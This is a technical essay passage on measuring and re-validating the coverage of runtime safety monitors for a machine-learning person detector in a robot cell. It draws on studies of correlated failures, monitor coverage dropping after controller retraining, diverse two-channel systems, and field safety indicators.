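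Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built a monitor that requires a camera network and a lidar network to detect the same objects around a vehicle. They evaluated it qualitatively, by driving a model car through prepared scenarios in a laboratory. Such a test can show that the alarm works when one sensor misses an object, but it can't show how often both miss the same one, in which case the monitor would raise no alarm.

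The Fraunhofer cell comes closest to what a plant needs. Counting how many of its 1,897 test misses the motion detector caught would give coverage on hard cases, and running the motion detector through a few weeks of ordinary production would give its false-trip rate.

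## When a coverage figure stops being valid

A coverage figure applies only to the monitor, person detector and place it was measured for. If the Fraunhofer engineers measured their motion detector's coverage and then retrained the person detector, the figure would no longer apply to the two together.

### Cases that are hard for both components

A monitor can earn credit only on people the detector misses, so the detector's weaknesses determine which cases count. Popov and Strigini put this into a formula. Let a(x) be the chance that the detector misses the person in situation x, and b(x) the chance that the monitor then fails to trip in time. They call a(x) the difficulty of the situation, and b(x) is the matching difficulty for the monitor. With E for the average over all approaches to the machine, their result amounts to

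P(uncaught miss) = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

where Cov(a, b) = E[ab] − E[a] × E[b]. This last term, the covariance, is positive when the situations that are hard for the detector are also hard for the monitor.

In the example below, half of the approaches happen by day and half at night. The monitor fails to catch 10% of detector misses by day and 90% at night, which averages 50%. Two detectors each miss 1% of people overall.

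| | Detector weak at night | Detector weak by day |
|---|---|---|
| People missed by day | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| People missed at night | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| E[a] × E[b] | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Cov(a, b) | +0.32% | −0.32% |
| Uncaught misses per approach | 0.82% | 0.18% |
| Coverage | 18% | 82% |

The same monitor has 18% coverage with one detector and 82% with the other, although the detectors have the same miss rate. Multiplying the average miss rates of detector and monitor would predict that both miss 0.5% of the time in either case. Popov and Strigini point out that this product isn't a safe bound, because nobody knows the sign of the covariance in advance. Shared weaknesses are common, though. Darkness reduces the information available to any system that uses a camera, and Fraunhofer's second person detectors probably missed many of the same people as the first.

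In principle, coverage under new conditions could be anything from 0 to 100%. Popov and Strigini think the extremes unlikely, but they want anyone who reuses a figure to argue how large the error could be. The argument works in their example of engineers testing a computer's protection against cosmic rays by exposing the computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in service. If the test radiation has the same mix and strikes the same places, faults become more frequent without changing in kind, so coverage carries over. But it doesn't carry over if a new fault arrives before the computer has recovered from the last one.

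Similarly, if a plant doubles its deliveries, the detector will miss people more often, but the monitor should catch the same share of those misses unless the hall gets so crowded that workers start blocking the cameras' view of one another.

### A controller that improved while its monitor lost coverage

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained a neural network to drive a car in the CARLA simulator and saved it at five stages of training. Each saved version, or controller, turns sensor data directly into driving commands. The monitor, which involves no learning and stayed the same throughout, uses lidar to track objects ahead and brakes when the car is about to get too close to them to stop.

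Each controller drove 2,400 scenarios, made from 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The team first ran every scenario without the monitor and recorded the controller's commands. They then replayed the same commands with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Otherwise, a false alarm could have slowed the car early, and it would never have met the hazard that the monitor was supposed to handle. Any alarm before those two seconds counted as false. Coverage was the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevented.

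The table shows the results in default traffic, with 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles on the map.

| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Between the second and fifth stages, the controller's own crash rate fell by 42%, but the car with the monitor crashed about as often as before. The controller had apparently learned to avoid the crashes that the monitor would have prevented, and the remaining crashes were harder to prevent. The last column comes from multiplying rounded figures, so the small rise from 0.120 to 0.125 may not be real. The rise was clearer at the other three traffic levels. With twice as many vehicles, the fifth controller crashed 26% less often than the second when neither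 had the monitor, but 18% more often when both had it.

Assuming that the coverage measured at the second stage still held at the fifth would have badly underestimated the crash rate. Averaged over the four traffic levels, that assumption predicts 0.107 crashes per km, 39% below the 0.174 that the team found. In default traffic alone, the error is about 44%.

The monitor's coverage fell even though it used a different sensor from the controller, as good practice recommends. In the two levels with extra vehicles, the share of safe moments in which it raised an alarm also rose, from 0.4% in the first stage to 0.8% in the fifth. A new detector can therefore put a monitor over its false-trip budget as well.

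Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect exists. They say it doesn't show how common the effect is, and that the numbers shouldn't be applied to a real vehicle. The car was immature, and even its best version crashed about every 3.4 km without the monitor. They used one sequence of training and recommend repeating it. Their set-up also left out crashes that a monitor causes, such as rear-end collisions after hard braking. They give no confidence limits, and each coverage figure comes from at most 600 crashes. But chance would be unlikely to explain a 19-point drop even if only 150 of those crashes were independent, one for each starting point.

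Coverage can drop without a loss of safety. Suppose a detector misses 100 people and the monitor catches 80 of those misses. Engineers retrain the detector on images from the monitor's trips, and it now finds 60 of those 80 people. It still misses 40, of which the monitor catches 20. Coverage has dropped from 80% to 50%, but 20 misses go uncaught both before and after. It would be dangerous to apply the old uncaught share of 20% to the new miss count, because that gives 8 uncaught misses instead of 20. Terrosi and colleagues raise retraining on the monitor's trips as an open question. The method is tempting for a plant because those trips are the easiest misses to collect.

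### Could a monitor be free of faults?

Retraining would matter much less if the monitor never failed. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses systems in which either of two channels can bring the machine to a safe state. Its starting point was the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, which has a main shutdown system with about 100,000 lines of code and a simple, hard-wired backup. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was faultless, but such a claim was conceivable for the backup.

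For two ordinary channels, the chance that both fail contains the same kind of covariance as before. Littlewood and Rushby replace the backup's failure rate with p_B, the probability that it contains any fault at all. If the main channel fails in a share p_A of cases, then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

If the backup has no fault, the system is safe whatever the main channel does. If it has one, the worst-case assumption is that it fails every time the main channel does. The covariance disappears because the backup either has a fault or doesn't, regardless of the situation, so a hard case doesn't make a fault more likely.

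For a detector with one dangerous miss per 1,000 hours and a monitor with p_B = 1%, the limit would be one uncaught miss per 100,000 hours. Retraining the detector would change only the miss rate, which makes the argument attractive here. Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for causes that affect both channels, such as a shared sensor. In their example, this allowance (10⁻⁵ per demand) is as large as the product of the other two terms (10⁻³ × 10⁻²).

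Probably no monitor of a person detector could qualify. Uncertainty scores and learned failure predictors can't, because their errors are much like the detector's. The Fraunhofer motion detector is a better candidate, because it is conventional software that engineers could check against a specification. But the specification would cover motion, and the monitor has to catch undetected people. A worker who kneels still to tie a shoe would not trip the monitor, even though the software met its specification. The Fraunhofer person detector also struggled with unusual poses, so the monitor's failures may again be correlated with the detector's.

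Littlewood and Rushby discuss the gap between a monitored property and the real event, using an incident on an American Airlines flight in 1997. A monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, so when they occurred it reset a data connection as failed. The cockpit displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The monitor had worked as specified, but the roll rates were real. How well a monitored property tracks the real event varies from case to case, so they treat it as a matter of reliability rather than perfection, which for a runtime monitor means measuring coverage.

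*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping machine learning out of a monitor's guards, the parts that decide when to intervene, so that engineers can verify them. In its example, the monitor's sensor still uses machine learning and needs its own safety argument. A plant can likewise verify the logic that compares a score with a threshold and stops the arm, but this doesn't improve the score. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that guards are hard to assure strongly if they need learned perception, but crude if they are simple enough to assure.

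A laser scanner that stops the arm for anything in its path comes closest to a faultless second channel, but it would also stop the arm for every delivery. The scanner could instead guard a small zone next to the arm that vehicles never enter, with the detector and its monitor covering the area farther out. The scanner needs checking too, since it can miss a person's arm reaching over its beam.

Even a simple check can lose its independence when engineers try to reduce false alarms. In 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel although other tanks held plenty. A separate component monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect this was meant to avoid false alarms. A plant would create the same weakness if it let the monitor trip only when the detector also reported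 low confidence.

### Changes that call for a new estimate

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to assess the detector and monitor together after every change to the learned component, and admit that this is much more work than testing each alone. ISO 13849-1 has no AI-specific requirements, so it doesn't specify when a retrained detector needs a new coverage test. The plant has to write its own rule, preferably before the first change.

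| Change | What the old figure no longer covers | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector, or a new confidence threshold | which people the detector misses | miss rate and coverage, plus false trips if the monitor uses the detector's output or activations |
| New monitor version or threshold | which misses the monitor catches | coverage and false trips |
| Moved or replaced camera | what hides people, and how large they appear | everything, on new recordings |
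| New site | layout, lighting, clothing and habits | everything, on new recordings |
| New work clothes or a new season | the mix of misses | coverage and miss rate under the new conditions, and false trips |
| Faster arm or longer stopping time | which misses are dangerous and which trips are in time | miss rate and coverage, recounted from the old recordings |
| More approaches of the same kind | the number of misses per hour | miss rate |

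A change of season can invalidate a coverage figure, and it is easy to overlook because it happens without anyone at the plant deciding to change anything. A plant that tested its monitor in June has no recordings of thick jackets or of low winter sun through the loading door. Staged walks in winter clothing can fill part of this gap early, but the stratum weights need updating once winter recordings exist. Until then, the plant can claim only the coverage of its worst stratum, and only if the winter misses resemble those it has staged.

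### Testing a retrained detector on stored recordings

Retraining leaves no list of changes to inspect. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes the same difficulty with robot skills, where a retrained policy has to be checked by statistical comparison on held-out episodes, which are recordings not used for training. A plant should therefore store complete recordings. If it keeps only the old detector's misses, the set will contain none of the people the old version detected but the new one misses.

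Comparing the old and new detectors on the same recordings can save a lot of reviewing. Popov and Strigini observe that a change to one component is certain not to make the system worse only if it introduces no new failures. Engineers therefore list every person the old detector found and the new one misses, and reviewers check only these cases instead of searching the silent frames again.

Suppose that in 100,000 recorded approaches the old detector and its monitor had three uncaught misses. The new detector misses eight people whom the old one found, and the monitor catches six of those misses. The new detector and monitor therefore have at most five uncaught misses in those recordings, the three old ones and two new ones. This limit holds only if the monitor works separately from the detector, as the motion detector does. A monitor that uses the detector's activations may react differently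 even to the misses that both versions share, so the tester has to rerun it on all of those too.

Engineers who test successive versions of a detector on the same recordings can fit the detector to those recordings, as they can with a monitor. To guard against this, someone outside the development team can keep the recordings and tell the engineers only whether each version passed. A tester can calculate how many misses the recordings must contain. For example, a plant might expect to test ten versions and want to claim 90% coverage for any that pass, with a 5% risk of error over the whole series.

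- If the engineers fixed all ten versions in advance, dividing the 5% by ten would call for 51 misses, all caught.
- If they see each result before building the next version, every test can lead to either of two successors. Ten tests then allow for 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible versions, and dividing the 5% by 1,023 calls for 95 misses, all caught.

The higher figure of 95 misses holds however the engineers use the pass-or-fail results, and it is far fewer than the 290 misses in ten fresh sets of 29. But each version needs 95 independent misses of its own. A stored set in which the first detector missed 200 people may contain only 60 misses by the tenth, so the plant has to keep adding recordings, which also bring in the latest clothing and lighting.

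### What field records can and cannot add

Once the cell is in operation, its log records every trip but no uncaught misses, so the false-trip rate soon becomes the best-known number in the safety case.

Suppose tests predicted ten dangerous misses per 10,000 hours, with the monitor catching nine, but it logs only five catches in that time. Two explanations fit the log equally well. The detector may have improved to between five and six misses while coverage stayed at 90%, leaving fewer than one uncaught. Or the detector may still miss ten people while coverage has dropped to 50%, leaving five uncaught.

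An absence of accidents is also weak evidence that a coverage figure still holds. If a cell runs around the clock with one dangerous miss per 1,000 hours, and one uncaught miss in ten ends in contact, about 92% of years would pass without an accident at 90% coverage, compared with about 65% at 50% coverage.

Field records are more useful as a warning that conditions have changed. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service to test whether the claims in a safety case still hold. For a monitor, these might include false trips per shift, the share of frames that score just below the threshold, and the number of caught misses. If the tests predicted nine catches in 10,000 hours, two or fewer would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so either the miss rate or the coverage figure is probably wrong.

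Such indicators don't supply a new coverage figure. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of safety-relevant learned components, notes that runtime monitoring typically reports whether a constraint has been violated but doesn't quantify confidence in failure probabilities. It adds that the current condition, such as rain or night, may also be uncertain, which makes it harder to assign field data to the right stratum.

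To find uncaught misses in service, a plant needs a record that depends on neither the detector nor the monitor. A laser scanner could provide one by logging what enters the zone without stopping the arm. Reviewers could then compare its log with the detector's output, as they do when mining recordings for hard cases. Each uncaught miss they find is a new test case and adds to a direct count of uncaught misses, which the coverage estimate was meant to predict.
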